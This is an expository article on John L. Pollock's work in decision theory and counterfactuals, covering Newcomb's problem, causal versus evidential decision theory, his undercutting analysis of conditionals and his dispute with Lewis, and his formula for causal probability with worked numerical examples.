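# John L. Pollock on counterfactuals and causal probability in decision theory

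## Newcomb's problem and two ways to weigh outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its actions will lead to. In most versions, the agent should list the possible outcomes of each action, judge how good and how probable each outcome is, and pick the action that does best on average. The American philosopher John L. Pollock (1940–2009) worked on the question of which probability the agent should use in this calculation. In most everyday choices the candidate probabilities lead to the same action, but in some cases they lead to opposite actions. The best known of these cases is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money.

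Pollock also spent years studying what makes a statement such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" true. The two interests are connected in decision-making, because an agent that wonders what an action will cause is wondering what would happen if it took that action.

### Expected value

Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, states the standard rule compactly and calls it "classical decision theory", a label that covers ideas from Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, Richard Jeffrey and others. The agent faces a set of alternative actions and divides up the possible outcomes so that exactly one of them must come about. Each outcome O has a utility U(O), a number for how good it is, and a probability PROB(O/A), which reads "the probability of O given action A". The expected value of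 A is then:

EV(A) = Σ U(O)·PROB(O/A)

An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given the action. A rational agent chooses an action whose expected value is at least as high as that of any alternative.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the words "given the action" matter. A student reasons that he shouldn't study for an exam because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studies. Suppose passing is worth 100, the effort of studying is worth −10, and his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, compared with 30 for not studying.

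The student was relying on dominance, the principle that an action is right if it does better than its rivals in every possible state of the world. Dominance fails when the action affects how likely each state is. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) traces how decision theory came to handle this problem. Savage's framework gave each state one probability, regardless of the action. Jeffrey's 1965 framework used conditional probabilities, which let a state's probability vary with the action, and this is enough to conclude that the student should study. In 1969, Robert Nozick published a case in which using conditional probabilities this way seems to be a mistake.

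### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. Nozick learned of it in 1963 through a mutual friend, the physicist Martin Kruskal. Nozick (1969) asks readers to imagine having "enormous confidence" in the powers of a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices. He gives no percentage, but Schmidtz and Wright assume, for the sake of calculation, that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

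A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction, and the million is in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the player to take that box alone. The player knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
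| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Here dollars stand in for utility, and the formula uses conditional probabilities. There is a 0.9 chance that the predictor foresaw the choice and the million is there, given that the player takes one box, and a 0.1 chance that the million is there, given that the player takes both.

EV(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

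EV(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

On this calculation, taking one box has a much higher expected value. With these prizes, the two choices would have equal expected value if the predictor were right 50.05% of the time, and any higher accuracy favours taking one box.

The second way to calculate the expected value uses the same probability p that the million is in the box for both actions. The million is already there or it isn't, and nothing the player does can change that.

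EV(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EV(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher, whatever p is. The prizes and the predictor are the same as before, and the only change is that the probability of the million no longer depends on the choice.

Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that "right 90% of the time" most naturally describes how often people do what the predictor said they would, whereas the first sum needs the probability of the prediction given what the player does. These two probabilities can differ greatly. If a predictor expects only one player in ten to take a single box, and 90% of the players in each predicted group do as predicted, then half of the people who take one box will find it empty. The standard version of the problem avoids this by stipulating the probability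 that the sum needs.

### The case for each choice

The argument for taking both boxes is that the prediction has already been made, and in either column of the table the player who takes both has $1,000 more. Schmidtz and Wright remark that if the opaque box became transparent, they would take both. A two-boxer can add that a player who knows they would take both whatever they saw inside has little reason to look before choosing.

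One-boxers argue that people who take one box get $900,000 on average while people who take both get about $101,000, so it is strange to call the second group the rational one. Two-boxers usually reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. They can grant that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction, and still hold that the rational act is to take both once the boxes are on the table. This position is consistent, but it implies that a rational agent would have reason to make itself choose irrationally.

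Some one-boxers think a perfect predictor would end the argument, since the player would then be choosing between a million and a thousand. Howard Sobel, a defender of causal decision theory, disagreed, arguing that even a player certain to find the million would have done better by taking both boxes.

That reply depends on a claim about what would have happened, and *Two-boxing is irrational* objects to two-boxers' reliance on it. Once a player believes he will take both boxes, he expects to leave with only a thousand. The paper argues that the only aim he can then cite is to get more than he would by taking one box, and that this aim cannot justify his choice. A two-boxer will answer that it is exactly the right aim. The dispute now depends on a statement of the form "if P were so, Q would be so", which is hard to judge without some account of when such statements are true.

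Redrawing the table does not help. Schmidtz and Wright point out that one can label the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken" instead. Neither choice then dominates, and a 90% chance that the predictor is correct makes taking one box look obviously best. Choosing between the tables requires knowing whether the states depend on the action, which was the student's problem. One-boxers can say that they do, because the million is probably there if the player takes one box and probably absent otherwise. Two-boxers can say that they don't, because the predictor acted before the player chose. Each side is right about one kind of dependence, and they disagree about which kind should guide a choice.

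### Evidence and influence

As Pollock puts it, conditional probabilities can reflect evidential or causal connections, and one cannot tell which from the number alone. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, although the first toss has no effect on the second. A conditional probability reflects this connection just as it reflects the effect of studying on an exam result.

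Nozick illustrated the difference with a case. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that was genetically linked to a propensity for academic work, and Tom did not have the disease. Joe would like to be an academic, but he notices that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. If the disease is bad enough, athletics has the higher expected value under the classical formula. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose on that basis. Joe's parentage was settled before he was born, so choosing athletics would be evidence that he had better genes but would not change them.

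Two-boxers think that Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the prediction in place of Joe's parentage. Pollock conceded that intuitions about Newcomb's problem conflict, and he preferred to argue against the classical rule from clearer examples, in which a hidden condition causes both a harmless inclination and a disease. That was a sensible choice, but a one-boxer can still accept the verdict about Joe and deny that Newcomb's problem is the same sort of case.

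Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by their ordinary conditional probability given the action, PROB(O/A), and so recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory holds that the weights must reflect what the action brings about, not what it is merely evidence for, and recommends taking both. The theories agree in the student's case because studying raises the probability of passing by helping to cause it. Both theories can use the same formula for expected value. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, notes that the formula does not specify which type of probability PROB is, and that one may read it as a causal probability.

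A causal theorist can still use correlations, since they are usually a good sign of influence and an agent often has little else to go on. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no bearing on the contents, but only one if they could not rule out such a bearing, or if they knew only how much each group of players wins on average. What the player knows about how the set-up works therefore matters a great deal. Pollock built his own treatment of the problem around this point in *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem* (2010). He argues that both standard arguments are incomplete until one considers how the predictor makes the prediction, and he ends up with a form of causal decision theory.

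The first causal theory came from Robert Stalnaker, who suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that an agent should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would obtain", in place of the conditional probability of S given A. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the idea in 1978, and Brian Skyrms (1980, 1982) and Lewis (1981) proposed versions that do not use probabilities of conditionals. Causal decision theory is still associated with conditionals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2023 proposal by Brian Hedden to rename it "counterfactual decision theory", a change J. Dimitri Gallow considers unnecessary.

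### Pollock's career and aims

By the time Pollock published his own version, the debate was more than twenty years old. He had studied physics, philosophy and mathematics at Minnesota and taken his doctorate at Berkeley in 1965. J. Christopher Maloney's obituary, in the *Repository* of johnpollock.us (2013), records posts at Buffalo, Rochester and Michigan before he moved in 1978 to the University of Arizona, where he stayed. Pollock was at Rochester when *Subjunctive Reasoning*, his first book on counterfactuals, appeared in 1976, and he returned to the subject in *The Foundations of Philosophical Semantics* (1984). His work on decisions came much later, with the paper "Causal Probability" in the journal *Synthese* in 2002, the book *Thinking about Acting* in 2006, and the Newcomb paper, which *Synthese* printed in 2010, the year after his death. His list of *Publications* (2013) describes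 the 2002 definition as related to Skyrms's, except that it uses objective probabilities in place of an agent's degrees of belief and does not take causal dependence as a primitive notion. The OSCAR project lay behind these later writings. Its goal, according to the johnpollock.us page *John L. Pollock*, was to formulate a general theory of rationality and implement it in an artificial agent. This helps explain why Pollock, in *Thinking about Acting*, sets aside what an ideal agent would do and asks what he should do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations". Such an agent knows little about the world and has limited computing power. A rule it could never apply is of no use to it, and Pollock held that this counts against theories that assume a complete set of subjective probabilities.

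Two notions, possible worlds and determinism, appear in both halves of Pollock's work. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and the actual world is one of them. Perry's *Semantics, Possible-Worlds* includes conditionals among the many things that philosophers have used possible worlds to analyse. In decision theory, Pollock also allows possible worlds to serve as outcomes when an agent wants to compare everything that might follow from an action. Determinism is the view that each complete state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In a deterministic world, an agent who took one box could have taken two only if something earlier, or the laws, had been different, so a theory of counterfactuals has to specify which of these to change, and by how much.

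## Pollock's analysis of counterfactual conditionals

Pollock chose to keep the laws of nature wherever possible and to let earlier facts change. He took about ten years to work out the details. *Subjunctive Reasoning* gave a first theory in 1976, a 1981 article replaced much of it, and chapter IV of *The Foundations of Philosophical Semantics* (1984) corrected the article. Pollock wrote in the 1976 book that it would not have been possible without the earlier work of Lewis and Stalnaker, and Stalnaker read the whole manuscript. Pollock later disagreed with both men about the details of a framework that all three accepted.

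### What makes a counterfactual true

Pollock's simple subjunctive, written P > Q, can be true just because Q would be true anyway. For example, if a doorbell's button is disconnected but a short circuit keeps the bell ringing all day, it is true that the bell would be ringing if a visitor pushed the button. The necessitation conditional makes the stronger claim that P *requires* Q, and it is false in this case. If the button were unpushed and the bell silent, pushing the disconnected button would not make the bell ring.

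Pollock's analysis of the simple subjunctive begins with a rule of inference, the generalized consequence principle. Suppose that if P were true, every statement in some possibly infinite set would be true, and that these statements together entail R. Then if P were true, R would be true.

Pollock calls a possible world a nearest P-world if every statement that would be true if P were so is true in it. These are the worlds that might be actual if P were so. P > Q is true exactly when Q is true in every nearest P-world. If P > Q is true, then Q is one of the statements that define the nearest P-worlds, so it is true in all of them. Conversely, if Q is true in all of them, those statements together entail Q, and the principle implies P > Q.

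Pollock claims that the nearest worlds are those that make P true with the least change to the actual world, so he has to specify what counts as a change. He can't count the loss of every true statement. Kratzer (1981), in *Partition and Revision*, shows why with an example. If she is tired, then "she is tired or toads can drive cars" is also true. If we keep that statement as a fact while supposing that she isn't tired, it follows that toads can drive cars.

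Pollock therefore counts changes only in simple states of affairs and their negations. In 1976 he defined a simple proposition as one that someone can know without induction and without first coming to know other propositions that entail it. One world involves less change than another only if the second includes all of the first's changes and at least one more. If each of two worlds includes a change that the other lacks, neither is nearer to the actual world.

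Preserving laws takes priority over preserving simple facts. Under the rule of legal conservatism, the laws of nature change as little as possible, so if P is consistent with the laws, every nearest P-world obeys all of them. Only a supposition that conflicts with a law, such as that copper didn't conduct electricity, requires a change in the laws.

### The switch, the wire and the light

These rules are still too weak to handle a simple electric circuit. The switch is open, the circuit is otherwise intact and the light is off. Because the battery and bulb are good, the laws of electricity imply that the light is on whenever the switch is closed and the circuit is intact. Anyone would say that if the switch were closed, the light would come on, not that the circuit would be broken.

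Yet once the switch is closed, the laws rule out an intact circuit with a dark bulb. Minimal change permits either keeping the circuit intact and letting the bulb light, or keeping the bulb dark and breaking the circuit. Neither set of changes includes the other, so it follows only that the light *might* come on.

The difficulty goes back to 1947, when Nelson Goodman raised it with the example of a dry match that nobody strikes. Tichy (1984), in *Subjunctive Conditionals*, explains why it looked hopeless. The facts to keep are those that would still hold if the antecedent were true, but a definition that describes them this way uses the conditional it is meant to define. Goodman set the problem aside as intractable.

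Pollock responds by looking at how each fact came about. Tichy gives the definitions from the 1981 version. A historical antecedent of a fact is a set of earlier facts that, together with the laws, implies it. A complete causal history of a fact contains the fact itself, a historical antecedent of it, historical antecedents of those earlier facts, and so on. The chain may stop at an ungrounded fact, meaning one that no earlier facts guarantee. P undercuts Q when P, given the laws, is incompatible with every complete causal history of Q. A fact that P undercuts need not be preserved when one supposes P.

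The light is off because the switch was open a moment before. A causal history of the light's being off includes either the open switch or earlier facts that led to the switch being open. The supposition that the switch was closed rules out both, so closing the switch undercuts the light's being off. This step assumes that the open switch was essential to keeping the light off, and Tichy points out that Pollock makes a parallel assumption about Goodman's match.

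The circuit is intact because somebody joined the wires and nobody has cut them since. That history is compatible with either position of the switch, so closing the switch does not undercut the circuit's being intact. In a deterministic world there is also a fuller history, the entire state of the world last week, which determines both that the circuit is intact and that the switch is open. This does not change the result, because undercutting requires ruling out *every* history, and closing the switch does not rule out the first one. So the circuit is still intact in all the nearest worlds where the switch is closed, and the laws of nature imply that the light comes on in them.

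### The dispute with Lewis over similarity

Like Pollock, Lewis and Stalnaker evaluate a counterfactual at the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, compares the three theories by the kind of ordering each allows.

| | Can two worlds tie? | Can two worlds be incomparable? | Must there be a closest world? |
|---|---|---|---|
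| Stalnaker | No | No | Yes |
| Lewis | Yes | No | No |
| Pollock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These formal differences reflect a disagreement about closeness, which Lewis explained as overall similarity. Pollock thought this was a mistake. Kit Fine had already raised a well-known objection to Lewis's account. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, but a world in which he pressed it and a tiny fault stopped the signal is far more like the actual world than one in which the war happened. Lewis answered by ranking respects of similarity. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, exact match of history comes next, and mere resemblance after the worlds diverge counts for little or nothing.

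On Pollock's account, the case works like the light. Pressing the button undercuts the peace that followed but not the wiring, since the peace came about because the button was not pressed. Pollock also uses priorities, so he can't claim to do without rankings. But he has the advantage of deriving the verdict from how the facts arose, whereas Lewis had to adjust his weights to fit verdicts people already accepted.

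The next case comes from Lewis's 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. Suppose a printed line that is a little under an inch long were more than an inch long. If closeness is similarity, a line of 1.1 inches is closer to the actual one than a line of 1.2 inches, a line of 1.01 inches is closer still, and no world is closest. Lewis therefore adjusted his truth condition so that P > Q is true if Q holds in some P-world and in every P-world at least as close as that one. It follows that if the line were more than an inch long, it would be less than 1.1 inches long, less than 1.01 inches long, and so on for every margin however small. No line over an inch long can satisfy all of these conditions, so the generalized consequence principle fails.

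Pollock treated the principle as decisive and concluded that the ordering does not measure similarity. His own measure avoids the absurd series because replacing the actual length with 1.1 inches and replacing it with 3 inches are different changes, and neither includes the other. The line might therefore be either length, which agrees with ordinary judgement.

Lewis replied that Pollock underestimates the problem. Like Pollock, he uses only all-or-nothing facts and comparison by inclusion in his example. Infinitely many independent facts hold, and we suppose that infinitely many of them had failed to hold. For any world that fits this supposition, another restores one of the lost facts and still has infinitely many failures, so no change is minimal. Avoiding this would require ignoring most of the respects in which worlds can differ, and Lewis thought it an open question whether an intuitively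 adequate theory could do that. Ordinary speakers don't suppose anything of this kind, but Pollock stated his principle without restriction, and the example shows that minimal change alone doesn't guarantee it.

Pollock's other complaint concerns an axiom of Lewis's logic:

[(P > Q) & ¬(P > ¬R)] → [(P & R) > Q]

In words, suppose that if P were true, Q would be true and R might be true. Then Q would be true if P and R were both true. Pollock's counterexample is a circuit with three switches, A, B and C, and two lights. Light 1 is on exactly when A is closed or B and C are both closed. Light 2 is on exactly when A or B is closed. All the switches are open, so both lights are off. Let P be "light 2 is on", R be "light 1 is on", and Q be "B and C are not both closed".

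The smallest changes that turn on light 2 are closing A alone and closing B alone. Neither closes both B and C, so P > Q is true. Closing A would also turn on light 1, so P > ¬R is false. The axiom then implies that if both lights were on, B and C would not both be closed. But there are two minimal ways to turn on both lights, closing A or closing both B and C, since neither includes the other. B and C might therefore both be closed, so the axiom leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

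If closing two switches counts as a bigger change than closing one, then A would be the closed switch, and the axiom would be safe. But the number of changes depends on how finely one divides the facts, and comparing changes by inclusion is less sensitive to that.

Lewis offered a better defence in reply to an earlier argument of Pollock's. He distrusted that argument because it relied on English sentences with "or" in the antecedent, which, as Barry Loewer had noted, behave oddly for separate reasons. The three-switch circuit doesn't depend on such sentences. But Lewis also conceded that nobody has in mind an ordering that compares every pair of worlds, asking "Why should we have one? How could we?" He proposed that usage leaves undecided which of many complete orderings is right. If two worlds are incomparable for Pollock, some of Lewis's orderings rank them one way and some the other.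 Lewis proved that, with finitely many worlds, a counterfactual is true on Pollock's semantics exactly when it is true on every such ordering, provided its parts are not themselves counterfactuals.

This preserves the axiom in the switch example, because no single ordering makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Closing B alone is always a smaller change than closing B and C. So on any ordering where closing B and C is at least as near as closing A, closing B alone is nearer than closing A. Light 1 would then be off if light 2 were on, which makes the axiom's second premise false. On the remaining orderings, closing A is nearer than closing B and C, and the conclusion is true.

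Lewis and Pollock disagree about the sentence "if light 2 were on, light 1 would be off". For Lewis it is true on some orderings and false on others. On Pollock's analysis it is false, because A might be the closed switch, and then light 1 would be on. Lewis acknowledged that his proof does not settle whether to call such sentences false or indeterminate. He said he preferred an ordering with ties but no incomparable worlds, but did not argue for it there. Pollock seems to be right about this case. Someone who has studied the wiring diagram knows that light 1 might be on, and it is hard to see what decision about usage remains to be made. This is only a small advantage for Pollock, though, since the two theories agree about which ordinary counterfactuals are definitely true.

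### How the theory changed

The 1976 analysis relied more on ranking facts by kind. In Kratzer's simplified account, laws have priority over "actual necessities", which have priority over simple facts. An example of an actual necessity is that anyone who drank from a certain bottle in the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's closet would die, because the bottle happens to contain rat poison. Pollock's full theory also used temporal priorities, which Kratzer leaves out.

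Kratzer tested the ranking on everyday stories. In one, Regina waits at a hanging bridge while her companion crosses. If the companion had walked faster and just stepped off the bridge, Regina might already have started across. But no law forbids her to go on waiting, so the ranking preserves her waiting as a simple fact. In another story, Hans and Babette spend the evening together at a restaurant. If Babette had gone to a different restaurant, Hans would have gone there too, but the ranking implies only that he might have. Kratzer considered adding a fourth rank for facts such as their spending the evening together, and asked how many ranks the theory would end up with.

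Undercutting accounts for the bridge example. Regina was waiting because her companion was still on the bridge, so supposing that the companion had left undercuts her waiting. Undercutting helps less with Kratzer's remaining example, in which a woman danced with three of the five men at a class. Kratzer says that if the woman had danced with at least four, any four might have been her partners. Minimal change keeps the original three, and nothing in the supposition undercuts those dances. However, many speakers would agree with Pollock that she would have danced with the same three and one more.

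Bigelow (1980), reviewing *Subjunctive Reasoning*, complained of the theory's "fierce technical complexities and inelegancies". He thought readers should weigh these against the extravagance of Lewis's much more elegant theory, on which other possible worlds exist just as the actual one does. Pollock abandoned his 1976 formal analysis, and his 1981 article made causal histories the key to the theory.

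Donald Nute and Pavel Tichy soon produced counterexamples to that version, using worlds where some things happen by chance. In Tichy's, a healthy dog must yelp one second after someone steps on its tail, but dogs can also yelp without any cause. A dog called Bowser is healthy, nobody steps on his tail, and he is silent. Surely he would have yelped if someone had stepped on it.

On the 1981 definitions, this conditional is false. Bowser could have yelped spontaneously, so no earlier facts guaranteed his silence. The silence is therefore ungrounded, and it is a complete causal history of itself. Stepping on his tail is compatible with silence, because he might have been unhealthy, so stepping doesn't undercut the silence. In some of the nearest worlds, therefore, somebody steps on the tail and Bowser stays silent. The broken circuit example has the same problem, with the wire in place of the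 dog's health.

The idea of undercutting still had some merit. Tichy also describes the reverse case, in which somebody does step on Bowser's tail and he yelps. It shouldn't follow that he would have yelped if nobody had stepped on it. Pollock's theory gets this right because the stepping helped cause the yelp. A rival theory by N. A. Blue gets it wrong, though it handles the case of the silent dog correctly.

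In 1984 Pollock repaired the definition of a causal history by using objective probability, the kind that appears in statistical laws. Earlier facts can now belong to an event's history without guaranteeing the event. Bowser's silence was very probable given that his tail was left alone, so the silence has a history, and stepping on the tail conflicts with that history. The analysis of counterfactuals therefore needs a theory of probability as well as a theory of laws.

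The repair doesn't help with another of Tichy's cases, which chapter IV does not discuss. John, who lives in Tucson, had to choose between equally attractive conferences in Boston and Los Angeles, and drove to Boston. If he had not been in Boston at the time he actually arrived, he might have been in Los Angeles. But his long drive and his being in Massachusetts one minute earlier are both compatible with his not reaching Boston. Pollock's theory therefore preserves them, and implies that John would have been stuck just outside the city.

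This difficulty does not involve chance. Tichy concluded that a counterfactual depends on something the speaker leaves unsaid, as well as on its two clauses and the facts. In his example, a traveller at five o'clock is an hour's drive from the airport and will catch a seven o'clock flight. "If it were seven, I would be missing my plane" is true on one reading and false on another. Pollock's result for John is a good reading of the sentence, the one on which history departs as little as possible from its actual course, but Tichy's case casts doubt on whether it is the only reading.

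### Laws, the past and causation

Legal conservatism applies to the past as much as to the future. If P is consistent with the laws and nomically implies Q, meaning that P together with the laws entails Q, then Q holds in all the nearest P-worlds. Suppose a match was struck and lit, and it is a law that a well-made, dry match surrounded by oxygen lights when struck. If this match had been well made, dry and surrounded by oxygen, and had not lit, then it would not have been struck. The antecedent and the laws are enough to entail this conclusion, even though it concerns a time before the match failed to light.

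Lewis disagreed. In ranking worlds, he allows a small, local breach of law in order to keep more of the past as it was, so he favours a world where somebody strikes the match and it inexplicably fails to light. Both views have awkward consequences. If determinism is true, Pollock must accept that any departure from what actually happened would have meant a different past all the way back, which raises a difficulty for decisions. Lewis must accept that whenever someone could have acted differently, some actual law would have been broken if they had. Pollock's verdict on the match, at least, is more natural, since people who hear that a good match didn't light tend to conclude that nobody struck it.

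Chapter V of the 1984 book uses these conditionals to analyse causation. The analysis is not obviously circular, because it defines a causal history in terms of laws, the order of events in time and objective probability, without relying on the concept of a cause. Tichy's earlier theory of conditionals presupposed causation, so it could not have served the same purpose. A falling barometer shows why counterfactuals are useful here. Low pressure makes the needle drop and also brings the storm, so the needle is a good predictor of the storm. But if the needle had not dropped, the storm might still have come, because the instrument might have jammed.

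## How Pollock defines causal probability

An action can be a sign of an outcome without causing it, as a barometer needle can be a sign of a storm. Pollock's causal probability, written C-PROB_A(O), is meant to measure how likely outcome O is to result from action A, leaving out whatever A merely indicates. It is based on the idea that an action's effects spread only forward in time. The agent should picture the world developing up to the moment of action, insert the action there, and follow the changes that result. Everything earlier keeps the probability it had before the action was inserted.

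Pollock's main example comes from Stalnaker. In it, smoking is mildly pleasant and harmless, but many people carry a gene that makes them want to smoke and also predisposes them to cancer. Smokers are therefore more likely than others to have the gene and to get cancer. However, someone who has the gene will still have it if they refrain from smoking.

### Averaging over possible pasts

Pollock begins by treating an action as happening at a single instant. A state of affairs predates the action if no part of it is later than that instant, and postdates the action if all of it is later. States that hold at that instant therefore count as predating the action, and Pollock assumes that the action cannot influence them.

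Suppose the world is deterministic. Then O will result from A if and only if the state of the world up to the moment of A includes some set of facts B such that A and B together nomically imply O. An agent may not know whether B holds. If B is the only such set, the causal probability of O is PROB(B), whereas the ordinary conditional probability PROB(O/A) is PROB(B/A). If the gene always led to cancer and nothing else did, the causal probability of cancer for a smoker would be the probability of having the gene. The conditional probability would be higher, because smoking is evidence of the gene.

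Where chance plays a part, the earlier facts and the action may only make O more or less probable, so Pollock takes an average. He starts with all the singular states of affairs that predate A, such as a particular person's having the gene, together with their negations. An A-world-state, W, is a maximal set of these that is nomically consistent with A. In other words, it is one complete past that the laws of nature allow to go with A. Each W, combined with the action, gives O some probability. Pollock multiplies this by the probability of W and adds up the results:

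C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(W)·PROB(O/A&W)

If there are infinitely many possible pasts, an integral replaces the sum. The ordinary conditional probability is an average of the same kind:

PROB(O/A) = Σ PROB(W/A)·PROB(O/A&W)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight each possible past. Conditional probability uses the past's probability given the action, while causal probability uses its probability without conditioning on the action.

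Pollock says it is easy to verify that C-PROB_A obeys the ordinary rules of probability. That is true only if the weights add up to 1, which requires A to be compatible with every past that the laws allow. Suppose one person in five had the gene, and it were a law of nature that nobody without it could smoke. Every A-world-state for smoking would then include the gene, and the weights would add up to only 0.2. If determinism is true, the same problem could arise for every action.

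### Leaving out irrelevant facts

No agent could list complete pasts or sum over them, so Pollock leaves out the facts that make no difference to O. He calls a set of earlier facts a shadow if, given the set and the action, adding any further facts from an A-world-state leaves the probability of O unchanged. No smaller part of the set may meet this condition. Because the condition covers every possible addition, two facts whose influences would cancel out both count as relevant.

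He then collects all the facts that appear in any shadow. A background, B, is a maximal combination of these that is nomically consistent with A. All the complete pasts that contain a given background make O equally probable, so one can group them together and add up their weights. This yields Pollock's first theorem:

C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(B)·PROB(O/A&B)

The simplest version of the smoking case has two backgrounds, having the gene and lacking it. The genes of a smoker's parents are also statistically linked to cancer, but they are not part of the backgrounds, because learning about them would not change the probability of cancer for someone who already knows whether they have the gene.

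Growing up on a nuclear waste dump would still be relevant, since it makes a difference even among people with the same gene. That makes four backgrounds, but another theorem lets the agent keep using two, because smoking is no evidence about where someone grew up, either among people who have the gene or among people who lack it. In general, an agent can average over just some of the relevant facts if, given those facts, the action is no further evidence about the others.

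If the action is not evidence about any of the backgrounds, PROB(B/A) equals PROB(B) for every background B. The two formulas then have the same weights, so C-PROB_A(O) = PROB(O/A). The student deciding whether to study could rely on ordinary conditional probabilities if studying were not evidence about backgrounds such as his talent or the difficulty of the exam.

Pollock thinks that causal probability and ordinary conditional probability agree in most cases. Where they differ, he expects causal probability to be easier to compute, because the agent can work forward one stage at a time without revising the probabilities of earlier stages. He therefore suggests taking causal probability as the standard, with which ordinary conditional probability usually agrees.

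Pollock compares his method with artificial intelligence research on the frame problem (how to infer what an action changes and what it leaves alone) because most current solutions also follow changes forward in time. He finds Buridan, a probabilistic planning program from 1995, similar in spirit, but its probabilities are causal only if the conditions it attaches to an action's effects include the relevant backgrounds.

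### The smoking gene in numbers

Suppose the probability of having the gene is 0.2 overall, 0.6 for people who smoke and 0.1 for people who don't. The probability of cancer is 0.8 for someone with the gene and 0.05 for someone without it, whether or not they smoke. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −100.

With conditional probabilities, the calculation runs as follows:

PROB(cancer/smoke) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

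PROB(cancer/abstain) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

EV(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.5 = −49

EV(abstain) = −100 × 0.125 = −12.5

Abstaining looks far better. With causal probabilities, the weight on the gene is 0.2 for both actions:

C-PROB_smoke(cancer) = C-PROB_abstain(cancer) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

EV(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.2 = −19

EV(abstain) = −100 × 0.2 = −20

Smoking is now better by the value of the pleasure, however common the gene is. If the agent notices a craving for cigarettes and raises their estimated probability of having the gene to 0.6, the values become −49 for smoking and −50 for not smoking.

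Evidential decision theorists reply with the "tickle defence", which starts from that craving. They argue that once the agent has taken the craving into account, the choice itself may provide no further evidence about the gene. The probability of having the gene would then be 0.6 given either action, and conditional probabilities would also favour smoking. This reply works only if the agent can notice whatever links the gene to the choice. Otherwise, the two theories still disagree.

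Pollock extends the definition to states that predate the action by stipulating that their causal probability is just their ordinary probability. The causal probability of having the gene is 0.2 whatever the agent does. Learning something about the past is different from acting, though, and it can change the weights. If P predates A, then

C-PROB_A(O/P) = Σ PROB(B/P)·PROB(O/A&B&P)

where the sum covers the backgrounds consistent with P. A smoker who learns from a test that they have the gene should therefore put the probability of cancer at 0.8.

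An outcome may also combine an earlier state E with a later one, L. Its causal probability is PROB(E)·C-PROB_A(L/E), so the causal probability of having the gene and getting cancer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. (Pollock's 2003 draft swaps the earlier and later states, evidently by mistake.) An agent can use conditional causal probabilities to evaluate a policy such as "have the operation if the test is positive". The definition is much more complicated for actions that take time and overlap with their backgrounds or outcomes.

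### Objective probability in place of degrees of belief

All these formulas use PROB, which many decision theorists take to measure the agent's degrees of belief. Pollock argues that such subjective probability makes sense, if at all, only for ideal agents. One objection is that the rules of probability, as he states them, give every necessary truth a probability of 1, but a person can lack justification for believing a complicated one. Another is that a conclusion inferred from two premises, each with a probability of 0.95, may have a probability as low as 0.9. Pollock infers that if justification were a matter of probability, people could not simply trust deduction from several uncertain premises, though they constantly do.

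Pollock (1992), in *The theory of nomic probability*, starts instead from the kind of probability that appears in statistical laws. The nomic probability of F given G is, roughly, the proportion of physically possible Gs that would be Fs. Because it covers possible cases as well as actual ones, a newly designed coin can have a one-half probability of landing heads even if nobody ever tosses it.

Nomic probabilities are about kinds of things, but a decision requires a probability for an individual case, such as how likely a particular agent is to have the gene. In a purely physical sense, she either has it or doesn't, so the chance is 1 or 0, which doesn't help her if she doesn't know which. Pollock derives the probability she needs by direct inference, which goes from a general probability to one for an individual, based on what the agent has reason to believe about that individual. He calls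 the result a mixed physical/epistemic probability. The inference is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. For example, she may begin with the rate of 0.2 for people in general and give it up on learning that half of her family have the gene.

Often the agent has too little information for this. She may know how common the gene is in her family and how common it is in her town, but not how common it is among family members who live in the town. As Pollock points out in *Probable Probabilities*, the probability calculus then allows any value between 0 and 1. He argues that an agent can still make reasonable estimates, and that she may assume two things are statistically independent if she has no information to the contrary. This would make causal probability much easier to use. An agent with no reason to think her action is evidence about the backgrounds could assume that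 it isn't, and use PROB(O/A).

A reviewer of *Causal probability* (2002), the paper in which Pollock defended his definition at length, thought the system was coherent. But the reviewer expected many readers to resist two notions it relies on, projectibility and the conditions that defeat an inference. A projectible property is one that supports generalizing from observed cases to new ones, and philosophers have found it hard to say which properties qualify.

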